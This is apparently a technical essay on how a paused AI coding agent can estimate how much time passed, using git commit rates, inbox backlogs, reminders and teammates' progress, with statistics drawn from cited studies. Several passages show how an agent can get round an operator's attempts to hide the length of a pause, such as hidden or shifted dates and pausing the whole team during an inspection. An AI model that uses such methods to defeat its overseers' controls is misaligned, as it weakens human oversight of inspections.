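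The committer date is better for the newest-date bound because it is normally the later of the two. But it can mislead an agent that estimates the gap by counting new commits. To *rebase* a branch is to re-apply its commits on top of a newer version of the code, and *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) points out that this always changes the timestamps of the re-applied commits. If a colleague rebases sixty old commits on Wednesday, all sixty get a new identifier and Wednesday's committer date, so they look like new work. At four commits a day, they would add 15 days to the estimated gap. The author dates still show the commits' real age. If an operator has hidden those dates, the agent can compare the commit messages with ones it read before the pause.

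### Wrong clocks and imported history

Commit dates normally come from the clock of the computer where someone made the commit, and users can also set them by hand. Flint and colleagues searched for impossible dates in about 54 million commits from GitHub and SourceForge, an older hosting site:

- About 50,000 commits had dates before 19 November 1990, when the version-control system CVS came out. Most contained a meaningless value such as zero, which computers read as 1 January 1970. Among those the researchers could check on GitHub, 90% came from a tool that copies history from Subversion, another older system.
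- Only 90 commits had dates later than the day the data was collected.
- In the GitHub data, about 28,500 commits had an earlier date than a commit they built on. That is roughly one in 1,400.

A date that is too late does the most harm to the newest-date bound, so it is reassuring that the search found only 90 future dates. But the search could not detect a date that was a few hours too late but already past when the search was run. The commits in the wrong order suggest that such errors are more common. Half of these commits were off by less than 2.7 hours in Kotlin projects, 7.9 hours in Java and 11 hours in Python. The researchers speculate that the causes are wrong time zones and badly set clocks.

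An agent can guard against wrong timestamps by relying on commits made on GitHub's website, which GitHub's servers date and sign. In one of the researchers' examples, a signed commit from 5:56 p.m. follows an unsigned one from 6:39 p.m., presumably because the unsigned one came from a computer whose clock was wrong. Checking the repository's own history for commits in the wrong order also helps, because 20 repositories account for 59% of the errors.

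Imported history inflates the commit count. When developers merged the bcachefs file system into the Linux kernel, they included its entire development history of about 2,800 commits, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. At the kernel's recent average of about 200 commits a day, an agent would have mistaken that one merge for two weeks of elapsed time.

Old dates can also distort the baseline. The history of the programming language Go begins with a commit dated 1972, apparently a tribute to the computer scientist Brian Kernighan, according to *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020). An agent that divided Go's commits by the 54 years since that date would get far too low a rate. The simplest remedy is to take the baseline from recent months. Flint and colleagues estimate that dropping all commits dated before 2014 would remove about 98% of the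 faulty ones.

### How commits are spaced

Commits come in bursts. Ma, Wu and Xu (2013), in *Dynamics of Open-Source Software Developer's Commit Behavior*, found that the waits between a project's commits roughly follow a power law, which means that most are short and a few are very long. Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues (2025), in *Bursts and Triggers*, measured this in 51 projects, each with at least four years of history and 50 contributors. They used the burstiness coefficient

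B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

where μ is the average wait and σ its standard deviation. B is 0 for a Poisson process and approaches 1 for extremely bursty activity. The average across projects was 0.54, and every project scored above 0.19.

If the waits are independent of one another, the dispersion factor follows directly:

φ = (σ/μ)² = ((1 + B)/(1 − B))²

A B of 0.54 gives a φ of about 11. In a repository with ten commits a day, that raises the error in estimating a four-day gap from 16% (15 hours) to 53% (about two days). Even the lowest B, 0.19, gives a φ of about 2.

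The waits are probably not independent, though, because one busy period can lead to another. Qarkaxhija and colleagues also looked for chains in which one developer edits another's code, the second responds unusually fast by editing a third's, and so on. Such chains were more common than expected by chance in 28 of the 51 projects, although that number ranged from 12 to 42 depending on the thresholds.

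Adejumo and Johnson (2025), in *An Empirical Validation of Open Source Repository Stability Metrics*, counted commits in 100 popular repositories over five years. On average, the standard deviation was 3.1 times the mean for daily counts and 1.45 times the mean for weekly counts. If days were independent, the weekly figure would be 1.16, so busy days must tend to fall in the same weeks.

The weekly figure is also the relative error when an agent estimates a one-week gap from a count. An agent that used the five-year average rate would be wrong by about 145%, compared with 40% for a repository with 70 commits a week and a φ of 11. Much of the difference probably comes from projects that grew or faded over the five years, and a recent baseline would avoid that part.

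Some of the unevenness is predictable. Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018), in *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?*, studied 86 open-source projects and one company's product. They found each project's eight busiest weekday hours for commits, typically from about 10:00 to 18:00. On average, these hours made up 24% of the week but had 60% of all commits, so the commit rate was almost five times as high during them as outside them. The share ranged from 31% to 91% between projects, so an agent should measure the pattern in its own repository. The hours are in each developer's local time, so a team spread across continents will have a flatter pattern.

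Issue activity also drops on weekends. *Abnormal Working Hours* (2017) found that the browser Firefox had 24% as many issue comments on a weekend day as on a weekday, and the phone system Firefox OS had 12%.

Merging also creates bursts, because a pull request usually delivers all its commits at once unless the team "squashes" them into one. The number of commits per pull request also depends on who wrote it. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains how the company tracks AI coding agents, gives an average of about 3.4 for Google's agent Jules and two for GitHub's Copilot agent. If a team switched from Copilot to Jules, its commits could rise by 70% even if it completed no more tasks. Pull requests are therefore a better unit to count than commits.

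### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is an extreme case of batch merging. Its developers prepare changes in separate repositories. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merges most of them during a two-week *merge window* at the start of each release cycle and spends the next seven or eight weeks mainly on fixes.

The news site LWN publishes counts of non-merge commits to the Linux kernel. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, reports 14,344 commits in a 70-day cycle, or 205 a day. The next cycle, for version 7.0, had 14,251 commits in 63 days, or 226 a day, according to LWN (2026). But Alden (2026), in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window*, counted 7,695 of them after only five days. An agent paused for exactly those five days would divide 7,695 by the cycle's daily average and conclude that it had missed 34 days.

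These figures are enough for a rough dispersion factor. The first five days had 7,695 commits, and the other 58 days averaged 565 per five days. Across the whole cycle, the mean for five days is 1,131 and the variance is about 3.7 million, which makes φ about 3,300. (A gap that only partly overlaps the busy days would catch fewer of those commits, so φ for a randomly timed gap is somewhat lower.)

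For a gap as long as a full cycle, the agent can compare commit counts across cycles. Version 6.14 had 11,003 commits, according to LWN. The figures in *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025) put 6.15 at 14,657 and 6.16 at 14,639. With 6.19 and 7.0 included, the five counts have a mean of 13,779 and a φ of about 177.

| Gap | Average commits | Error if φ = 1 | Measured φ | Error with measured φ |
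|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,131 | 3% (4 hours) | 3,300 | 170% (8.5 days) |
| 9 weeks | 13,779 | 0.9% (13 hours) | 177 | 11% (7 days) |

A simple count of kernel commits is useless for estimating a five-day gap and wrong by about a week for a nine-week one. The Poisson model predicts much smaller errors because the kernel has so many commits.

Most of this variation follows the release schedule, so an agent that knows the schedule can estimate the gap more accurately. It could compare the start of one merge window with the start of another, though the pace still differs. *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (Corbet, 2026) reports 3,855 commits after four days. An agent assuming 7.0's opening pace would have estimated two and a half days. Totals for complete windows are more consistent. LWN's *The rest of the 7.1 merge window* reports 12,996 commits for 7.1, and 7.2 had 13,412.

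The tags are even more useful. Torvalds ends the merge window by releasing a first candidate, such as 7.1-rc1, and usually releases another every Sunday. If the latest tag was 7.1-rc2 before the pause and is 7.1-rc5 now, three Sundays have passed. This estimate has a standard error of two days, as with a log that rotates weekly, and the agent doesn't need a date or a change rate to make it.

### How quickly rates go out of date

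In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said the platform had 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). That pace would produce about 14 billion in a year. An agent that estimated gaps from the platform's total commits but still assumed the 2025 rate would overestimate every gap by a factor of 14, so a one-day pause would look like two weeks.

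The true growth may be smaller. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports 27.7 million public commits in the week of 29 September 2025 and 57.8 million in the week of 16 March 2026, which is 2.1 times as many after 24 weeks. The September figure corresponds to 1.4 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1 billion for 2025. Conffab also describes GitHub's total for the year as 986 million "code pushes", and one push can contain several commits, so Daigle's two figures may not count the same thing. The public figures also leave out private repositories, which could have grown faster. Even at the lower estimate, a rate measured six months ago would be wrong by a factor of two.

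Few agents will see a count for the whole platform. They are more likely to err by guessing an unfamiliar repository's rate from platform totals, or from what a language model learned about typical repositories from year-old training data.

The commit rate of a single repository may not have risen at all. Version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, released in April 2026, had slightly fewer commits than version 6.16, released the previous July. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) argues that people use AI to create software that nobody would otherwise have written, so part of the platform's growth comes from new projects. The growth is also uneven among existing projects. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests by coding agents, in which one developer usually did all the reviewing,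 so a large project with many reviewers may have changed much less.

A stable rate can also start to rise. Techstrong IT reports that version 7.2 of the Linux kernel, released in August 2026, was the second-largest in the kernel's history, and that Torvalds called the larger numbers the "new normal".

It is therefore safer to estimate the rate from the same repository just before the pause. Suppose a repository's commits grow about 3% a week, as fast as Conffab's public total, and the gap lasts a week. A baseline from the previous year would make the estimate twice as long as the true gap, while one from the previous four weeks would make it only 8% too long. At ten commits a day and a φ of 11, the shorter baseline has a random error of about 20%, compared with 5% for a year, but this increase is much smaller than the overestimate it avoids.

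### Coding agents at weekends

People commit much less at weekends, but AI coding agents may not. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) compares the average number of pull requests on weekdays and weekend days between 11 May and 28 October 2026:

| Coding agent | Per weekday | Per weekend day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 90,516 | 91,705 | +1.3% |
| Codex | 28,227 | 26,197 | −7.2% |
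| Cursor | 10,599 | 9,418 | −11.1% |
| Jules | 5,071 | 4,992 | −1.6% |
| Copilot | 2,708 | 2,110 | −22.1% |
| Devin | 1,348 | 1,198 | −11.1% |
| All six | 138,469 | 135,620 | −2.1% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and without it the weekend drop is 8.4%. Both figures for the drop are far smaller than the 76% drop in issue comments for Firefox.

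The sample covers only public repositories, so it leaves out most company work, which probably follows office hours more closely. It also covers only pull requests with a visible sign of the agent's involvement. According to Amplifying, 13 of the 35 agents it tracks leave no such sign, and teams can switch the signs off for others. The counts for Copilot, Jules and Devin are exact, but those for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are estimates. Amplifying says its largest estimates can vary by 30 to 40% between measurements, though it considers the daily figures stable. It does not publish its search queries, so nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

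The size of the weekend drop has also changed. In an earlier version of the same table, the 9 June snapshot of Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), the drop was 13.5% overall and 14.4% for Claude Code. It seems safe to say that these agents slow down much less at weekends than people do, but not that their activity stays constant all week.

When a repository's weekly rhythm weakens, its old commit pattern becomes misleading. In the earlier example of a repository with forty commits a week, all in working hours, five new commits since Friday afternoon meant a gap of 69 hours. Suppose coding agents now make those forty commits, spread evenly over the whole week, day and night. Five commits then take only about 21 hours, so if the paused agent still assumed a quiet weekend, its estimate would be more than three times too long.

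Once the agent has learned the new pattern, it can now tell Saturday morning from Sunday night. But the error for five commits is about nine hours, compared with a few when the weekend was certain to be quiet.

Most repositories probably fall between these extremes. Agent-marked pull requests made up 32.5% of Amplifying's sample in late September. If those drop by 2.1% at weekends and everyone else's activity drops as much as Firefox's comments did, a weekend day would have about half as many changes as a weekday. Dependency bots also complicate this estimate because they follow their own schedules. They opened 19% of the 600 recent pull requests in the August sample from Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026).

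The weekly pattern can go out of date as quickly as the rate. The agent-marked share was 17.4% in Amplifying's June sample, so it nearly doubled in under four months. An agent that learned its repository's weekend pattern in spring should check it again before relying on it in autumn.

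## Message backlogs

After an agent stops, people and programs keep sending it messages that nobody handles, so the unread backlog grows with the gap. If the messages show when they arrived, the newest date gives the best estimate of the gap, as with commits. If an operator has hidden the dates, the agent can still estimate the gap from the number of unread messages.

Suppose the coding agent's inbox was empty at 14:10 on Tuesday. At 10:20 on Thursday, the agent finds 30 unread messages, of which 11 are automatic build reports, 13 are new questions from colleagues and 6 are reminders about those questions. The true gap is 44 hours and 10 minutes.

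### Messages that arrive anyway

Newsletters, alerts and scheduled reports arrive whether or not the agent is running. Suppose build reports go out every four hours, starting at midnight, and the agent finds eleven new ones since it last looked at 14:10 on Tuesday. The eleventh went out at 8:00 on Thursday and the twelfth is due at noon, so the gap is between 41 hours 50 minutes and 45 hours 50 minutes. As with a log that rotates every night, the agent needs only the schedule and the time of its last look to convert the count into a gap.

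Alerts triggered by faults are less reliable, because a broken server may send sixty in one bad hour.

Colleagues send questions at irregular times, but their average rate can be used to estimate the gap. If the agent usually receives seven questions a day, a backlog of thirteen suggests a gap of about 45 hours, with an error of about 12 hours.

### Messages that react to silence

The six reminders exist only because the agent did not answer. An agent that added them to the questions and divided 19 by seven would estimate 65 hours, nearly a day too long.

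Reminders are more useful if the agent counts them separately. Suppose every colleague sends one reminder after waiting a time d for an answer. In a gap of length T, questions arrive throughout, but only those older than d have drawn a reminder. With Q questions and R reminders, the share of questions without a reminder should be close to d/T, so

estimated gap = d × Q/(Q − R)

If d is one day, this gives 13/7 days, or about 45 hours, with an error of about 11 hours. The agent needs to know only how long its colleagues usually wait, not how many questions it normally receives.

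Reply times are an indirect guide to that wait. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied more than two million Yahoo Mail users. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and over 90% within a day, although replies to messages sent at night or on weekends were slower. Someone who has heard nothing for a day has therefore waited longer than most replies take. The study did not look at reminders, and its figures cover pairs who emailed each other regularly, so a stranger might wait longer.

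If colleagues repeat their reminders, the backlog grows roughly with the square of the gap's length. The table assumes seven questions a day and a one-day wait before each reminder.

| Gap | Questions | Reminders, if each person sends one | Reminders, if each person sends one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 days | 28 | 21 | 42 |
| 7 days | 49 | 42 | 147 |
| 14 days | 98 | 91 | 637 |

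Few people would send thirteen reminders about one question, so the last column fits automatic reminders from a task tracker better than reminders from colleagues.

The wording of a reminder can also help estimate the gap, though it sets only a minimum. "Did you see my question yesterday?" means that at least one midnight passed between the two messages. If the question arrived after the agent last checked, "I asked you this last week" rules out a gap of a few hours. Even "are you there?" suggests that the silence had become unusually long for that sender. The text can also contain an exact date, because many email programs put the day a message was sent above the quoted copy. That line remains even if the date in the message's header is hidden.

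An agent also receives fewer messages when it stops answering, because some messages are replies to its own. Kooti and colleagues found an average of 3.8 emails in a thread. If a colleague starts the thread and the two sides take turns, the colleague sends about two of those emails when the agent answers, but only one when it doesn't. An agent that learned its message rate while it was answering would therefore expect about twice as many messages as arrive during the gap, and would estimate about half the gap's true length. Counting new threads instead of messages avoids this error.

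### Measured arrival rates

Microsoft reported in 2025 that the average worker received 117 emails a day and 153 Teams chat messages per weekday. The data ended in February 2025 and excluded schools, universities and customers in the European Union. Together, that makes 270 messages on a working day. If the messages arrived as a Poisson process, an agent with such an inbox could measure a one-day gap to within about 6%.

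Email rates vary widely between inboxes. The nine university employees in *Learning to Ignore* (2020) received 376 emails a week on average, but the four faculty members averaged 560 and the five staff members 229. Only 30 of the 376 were mass emails or newsletters from the university. An agent's inbox could be far busier or quieter than these employees' inboxes.

Rates also change over time. MediaPost's *If It's Tuesday, Count On 87.1 Emails* reports that 565 customers of the software company EmailAnalytics received an average of 83.6 emails per working day in February 2021. The company's own report a year later, EmailAnalytics (2022), gives a weekday average of 66.5. The later figure excludes spam, but spam made up only 2.6 emails a day of the earlier one. An agent that still used the earlier rate would underestimate every weekday gap by about a fifth.

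### Why correspondence comes in bursts

Messages cluster more than a Poisson process predicts, and researchers have disagreed about the reason. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási found that the probability of a wait between one person's consecutive emails fell roughly in inverse proportion to its length, which makes very long waits much more common than in a Poisson process. He explained this with a model in which a person keeps a list of tasks, each with a random priority. At every step, the person does the highest-priority task and adds a new one. The person does most new tasks almost at once but leaves a few low-priority ones on the list for a very long time. If the person picks tasks at random instead, the long waits disappear.

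In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) replied that people's daily and weekly routines explain the long waits without any priorities. In their model, a person begins email sessions at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week, and sends several emails in quick succession in each session. Across 394 accounts at a European university, a standard statistical test rejected their model for one account and the simple power law for 344. *On universality in human correspondence activity* (Malmgren, 2009) extended the explanation to letters.

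Correcting for routines does not remove all the bursts, however. In *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011), Jo, Karsai and colleagues stretched or compressed time in a record of 322 million phone calls so that every hour of the week was equally busy. For one very active caller, the burstiness coefficient B fell from 0.47 to 0.25. If the waits are independent, that lowers the dispersion factor φ from about 7.7 to 2.8. This result is consistent with the model of Malmgren and colleagues, which has sessions as well as routines. The remaining disagreement is over what causes the sessions, and *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) treats the rival explanations as complementary.

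Whatever the cause, an agent estimating its gap should allow for the time of day and the day of the week, and count conversations instead of single messages. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, tried counting conversations in the leaked chats of a criminal group. They merged messages sent from one person to another within an hour of each other. For the summer of 2020, this reduced 789 messages a day to 141 conversations, and the waits fit the Poisson model better, though still not fully.

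That is 5.6 messages per conversation. If every conversation were that long, φ would be 5.6, and the error for a one-day gap in Microsoft's average inbox would be 14% instead of 6%.

The email and phone studies timed everything a person sent, but any one inbox receives only part of it. If a colleague's messages have a φ of 7.7 and one in ten goes to the agent at random, the messages the agent receives have a φ of only 1.7. This reduction depends on the random selection, so it doesn't apply when a colleague sends the agent five messages in a row.

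### Friday evening to Saturday, or to Monday

Quiet weekends leave an estimate of the gap uncertain by two full days. *Refactoring Technical Support to Reduce Interrupts of Developers* (2015) counted 3,446 weekday messages in a support chat, but only 49 on Saturdays and 3 on Sundays.

Suppose the agent last checks its inbox at 18:00 on Friday. Its colleagues send an average of one message every two hours until midnight, and then one every 24 hours until 9:00 on Monday. The agent can expect 3.4 messages if it resumes at 9:00 on Saturday and 5.4 if it resumes at 9:00 on Monday. If it finds four, the count is almost no help in telling which gap occurred, because the probability of four messages is 18% after the 15-hour gap and 16% after the 63-hour gap. Reminders probably won't help either, because someone who asked a question on Friday evening may not expect an answer before Monday.

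Messages that ignore the weekend resolve the ambiguity:

| Message | By 9:00 on Saturday | By 9:00 on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' messages (expected) | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Hourly automatic alert | 15 | 63 |
| Daily report at 7:00 | 1 | 3 |
| Weekday report at 7:00 | 0 | 1 |
| Sunday newsletter | 0 | 1 |

The agent can use the hourly alerts to determine the length of the gap to within an hour. If it knows that a newsletter normally goes out on Sunday, a single new issue is enough to show that Saturday has passed.

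An inbox of ordinary email may not have this problem. EmailAnalytics found that its customers received about 22 emails on each weekend day, so a weekend would add about 44, which is hard to mistake for one night's mail. By contrast, Fortune reports that weekend emails made up 2% of the week's total, citing figures from Axios HQ, which makes software for internal company updates. The difference may come from marketing and other automatic mail. If so, an operator who filters out junk to help the agent focus also removes some of its best evidence that a weekend has passed.

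The mix of messages is another clue. *Characterizing Reading Time on Enterprise Emails* (2020) found that people were almost twice as likely to receive emails from hotels on weekends as on weekdays.

Workplaces are quiet on different days. Only slightly more than half the staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory work on a given Friday, and *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network* (2014) shows a matching drop in email. *On the Digital Daily Cycles of Individuals* (Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki, 2015) mentions a group of hackers whose activity matched Tehran's, with a dip at lunchtime and little or no activity on Thursdays and Fridays.

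Aledavood and colleagues also had to infer the time from message traffic, because the timestamps in one of their email datasets counted from an unknown start. They assumed the two quiet days each week were the weekend and the quietest hour was 4 a.m. An agent could use the same method to check dates it distrusts. If an operator had moved every date forward by three days, the inbox would seem to go quiet on Tuesdays and Wednesdays.

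### What breaks the count

A full mailbox rejects new mail, so its message count gives only a minimum length for the gap. A mailbox with room for 2,000 messages fills in 17 days at 117 a day. Automatic deletion also limits the count. If a chat service deletes messages after 30 days, an agent that receives ten a day will find about 300 after any longer gap. Messages that a server has delayed are also missing from the count.

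When a service combines several events in one notification, such as "12 new comments", the agent should add up the numbers inside the notifications. A daily digest is easier to use, since seven digests mean about seven days have passed, however many events each one lists.

In a shared inbox, colleagues may answer for the agent. Messages they open no longer appear as unread, so the agent should count everything that has arrived since it last checked, including messages others have read or archived. Early answers also prevent reminders. If colleagues had answered three of the coding agent's oldest questions within a day, it would have found three reminders instead of six, and the formula above would give 31 hours instead of 45.

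Senders may also stop writing because they have heard that the agent is paused or have given up. If ten colleagues each stop after two unanswered messages, they add twenty messages to the backlog whether the gap lasts a week or a year.

On 22 October 2021, one member of the criminal group began sending the others instructions for switching to a new chat server, and 139 copies went out within four minutes. Many members soon wrote much less on the old server, but some very active ones stayed for a long time. Cornell and colleagues put the main change at the start of December. Traffic on the old server averaged 162 messages a day over the ten months before that date and 122 a day over the three months after it. An agent that read only the old server and kept using the earlier rate would have underestimated the length of a gap by about 25%.

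Much of the group's traffic had disappeared long before the move. Between the summers of 2020 and 2021, the average fell from 789 messages a day to 162, so an agent using a year-old rate would have estimated a five-week gap at about one week. Counting conversations instead of messages would have reduced the error from a factor of 4.9 to 3.2.

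## Progress by other agents and human collaborators

A step in an agent's own project is more informative about the length of a gap than a stranger's commit or message, which the agent can only count. The agent usually knows what the step was, who was doing it and how long it should take.

Suppose the coding agent works with another AI agent. When the coding agent last checked, at 14:10 on Tuesday, its teammate had just begun a data conversion that normally takes six hours and never less than four. The coding agent next checks on Thursday, without knowing the day, and finds the conversion complete, so it can infer that at least four hours have passed. If its only evidence were one anonymous commit in a repository that receives four a day, the 95% range for the gap would be nine minutes to 33 hours.

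When steps have to follow one another, their minimum times add up. If the teammate has since run a 90-minute test on the converted data and written a report that takes at least an hour, the gap is at least six and a half hours.

The agent will also come across this evidence without looking for it, because it has to read the current state of the project before it can continue. It can work without opening a news page or testing an old bookmark.

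### Signs of a gap in a shared project

What the agent can see depends on how the team divides its work. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature that lets several copies of its coding agent work together. The copies share a list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. The software automatically unblocks a task once every task it depends on is complete.

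Some teams record the progress of tasks in the repository. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by adding a text file to a shared folder and removed the file when they finished. Course slides from UT Austin show a simplified version in which the claim, the finished work and the release are separate commits. An agent could learn from such a history how long tasks usually take, but it should count tasks rather than commits, because each task produces three commits.

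| Sign | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate has finished a task | At least the shortest time the task could take has passed | The task was nearly done before the pause |
| A dependency has arrived a day early | The agent has lost about a day | The teammate was quick |
| The agent's branch is many commits behind | The number of commits divided by the team's rate | One merge added a large batch |
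| The branch now conflicts with other work | Enough time for someone to edit the same lines | The team often edits the same files |
| A teammate has taken over the agent's task | The silence exceeded the team's time limit | The operator reassigned it because of the pause |
| Others have settled a question put to the agent | They got tired of waiting | Someone else knew the answer |

Conflicts are a poor measure of time unless the agent knows how often they occur in its own team. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared two versions of the software that coordinates agents at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Both versions used the same model to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine. The old version produced over 70,000 conflicts in about two hours before the team paused it, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

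A reassigned task helps estimate the length of a gap only if the team has a rule about when teammates may take over an inactive task. If they may do so after two hours without activity, a takeover implies a gap of at least two hours. Any team whose members claim tasks probably needs such a rule. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes early experiments in which agents sometimes forgot to release a claim or failed while still holding one.

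### Comparing progress with a peer

If a peer works through similar items at the same speed, the agent can estimate the pause from how far it has fallen behind. Let s be the speed in items per hour, and D the number of items by which the peer has moved further ahead than expected. Then

estimated pause = D/s

Suppose the coding agent and a peer are each converting 120 test files, at an average of two an hour. Both had finished 20 at 14:10 on Tuesday. The agent converted two more before the operator paused it. At 10:20 on Thursday the peer, which works day and night, has converted 108 files and the agent 22. The difference, D, is 86 files, so at two files an hour the estimated gap is 43 hours.

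Subtracting the agent's own files also removes the time it spent working, so the result is only the pause, not the whole gap. The agent therefore doesn't need to estimate how long it worked, which it may do badly.

The error depends on how much the time per item varies. Let c be the standard deviation of that time divided by its average. If the peer finished N items since the last look and the agent finished n,

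standard error of the pause ≈ c√(N + n)/s

If files take 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, c is 0.5 and the error is 2.4 hours. If instead fourteen files in fifteen take 15 minutes and the other one takes four hours, the average is still 30 minutes, but c is about 1.9 and the error is nearly nine hours.

The agent also has to know the speed. If it estimated the speed from the 40 files that the two agents had finished by Tuesday, and c is 0.5, the estimate is uncertain by about 8%. That raises the total error from 2.4 hours to about 4 hours, which is still much less than the error of about 16 hours from counting anonymous commits that arrive at a rate of four a day over the same gap.

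The comparison fails if the peer stops too. This peer runs out of files after 50 hours, so a week-long pause would look the same as a two-day one. A peer that needs a person's approval may also be idle at night or on weekends. Amplifying's weekend figures fell for Copilot but not for Claude Code, which suggests that agents differ in how closely they follow the human week.

Progress can also slow because the remaining items are harder. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Two days after the first automated test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Getting every test to pass on Linux took another day and a half. An agent that missed that day and a half and assumed the earlier speed of about 20 files an hour would have estimated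 the gap at little more than an hour.

### Team size

With more agents, shorter pauses leave a visible trace. If 20 agents each make two commits an hour, the team makes 40 an hour, so about seven commits appear during a ten-minute pause. The table assumes that commits arrive independently.

| Agents | Commits in ten minutes | Time until at least one commit is 95% likely | Shortest gap the agent can estimate to within 10% |
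|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 90 minutes | 50 hours |
| 20 | 7 | 4.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 64 | 21 | 1.4 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 2,000 | 667 | 3 seconds | 1.5 minutes |

These commits are evidence of a pause only if the agent thinks less time has passed than the team would normally need to make them. Suppose an agent in the team of 20 believes only one minute has passed. If it were right, the chance of finding seven or more commits would be about one in 150,000.

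More agents don't always produce more commits. Lin found that when Cursor's agents had to lock a shared file to claim their tasks, 20 of them slowed to the throughput of two or three. At that rate, a ten-minute gap would contain about one commit instead of seven.

### Commit rates in published runs

Several companies have published accounts of large teams of agents, though none set out to measure pauses. Besides the Bun, SQLite and C compiler projects, the best documented is a web browser that Cursor's agents built over about a week. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the project peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin recalled about 2,000 agents running at once and "thousands of commits per hour".

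| Project | Agents at once | Duration | Commits | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun (Sumner) | About 64 | 11 days | 6,502 | Commits per agent, time per item |
| Browser (Lin, Willison) | About 2,000 at peak | About a week | Nearly 30,000 | Commits hour by hour, time per item |
| C compiler (Carlini) | 16 | Two weeks | Not given | Commits, length of each session |
| SQLite, old system (Lin) | Not given | About two hours | 68,000 | Number of agents, time per item |
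| SQLite, new system (Lin) | Not given | Four hours | About 1,000 in the first two | Number of agents, time per item |

(The Bun figure leaves out merges. With the 276 merges that *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counted, it matches Sumner's other total of 6,778.)

Two commits per agent per hour is plausible for a busy day but high for a whole project. If all 64 agents ran throughout, the Bun team averaged 0.4 commits per agent per hour, and 2.5 on its busiest day. The browser team made about 0.5 per agent per hour at its reported peak of 1,000 commits an hour. A team of 20 working at Bun's average pace would make one or two commits in ten minutes. Bun's average is low partly because half the agents reviewed code instead of writing it. In each group of four, one agent made a change, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections.

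Missing commit counts can't be reliably estimated from line counts. A repost of *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gives line and commit totals for three more Cursor projects, but not the number of agents or the time taken. The averages are 74 lines per commit for a tool that analyses Java code, 82 for a Windows 7 emulator and 133 for a copy of Excel. The browser averaged at least 33 and Bun about 155. At those rates, the C compiler's 100,000 lines could have taken anywhere from about 650 to 3,000 commits.

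Sumner's account is the most useful because it gives the number of commits in each hour. The average was 28, but 27 hours had none and the busiest had 695. The variance of these counts is about 200 times their mean, so an estimate of a one-hour gap would have an error of about 270%, compared with 19% under the Poisson model.

Longer gaps are not much easier to estimate. An agent paused for the whole of 6 May would have missed 3,806 commits and, using the average commit rate, estimated a gap of nearly six days. If it had been paused for the whole of 10 May instead, it would have missed 55 commits and estimated two hours.

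This is partly because the work went through phases. Around noon on 4 May, while the agents were writing new code, three commits added about 252,000 lines in one hour. Two days later, the team was correcting some 16,000 compiler errors, and 695 commits in an hour added only 44,000 lines. An agent that knows the plan can use the rate for the right phase, but accidents are harder to correct for. Sumner reports that a single slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes, and that the machine crashed several times. All the agents shared that machine, so the progress of 63 peers did not provide 63 independent estimates of elapsed time.

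The commit rate depends on the coordinating software as much as on the number of agents. Cursor's old system made commits about 70 times as fast as the new one on the same task, and Lin attributes much of the difference to wasted work. An agent that still used the old rate would mistake a 70-minute gap for one minute. The new system can also run much faster, peaking at about 1,000 commits a second. At that rate, an agent that compared the commit history before and after a one-second pause would easily notice the gap.

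### Pausing the whole team

An operator can prevent the comparison with peers by pausing all the agents together, so that none gets ahead and the team's own commits stop. In a team of 20, however, a two-hour inspection of one agent takes up 40 agent-hours instead of two and delays the whole project by two hours. That may well be acceptable for a short inspection, but over a 43-hour pause the other 19 agents would lose 817 hours of work.

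A large team of agents can be stopped, since Cursor paused the old SQLite run partway through. Lin told Willison that stopping the browser run was the only way to intervene in it, because nobody could redirect the agents once they had started.

Jobs that run elsewhere may continue after the agents stop. For example, the Bun team tested its code on separate build servers, so a test in progress could finish during the pause. If a 90-minute test had only just started when the agents stopped, an agent that finds the result when it resumes can infer that at least about 90 minutes have passed. The operator can avoid this by letting such jobs finish before pausing the team, but this delays the inspection.

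Resuming a session may also leave traces. When a session of Anthropic's agent teams ends, the software keeps the task list but deletes the directory that holds the agents' mailboxes. An agent that noticed the missing messages would know that the session had ended, but not how long ago.

### Giving the paused agent separate work

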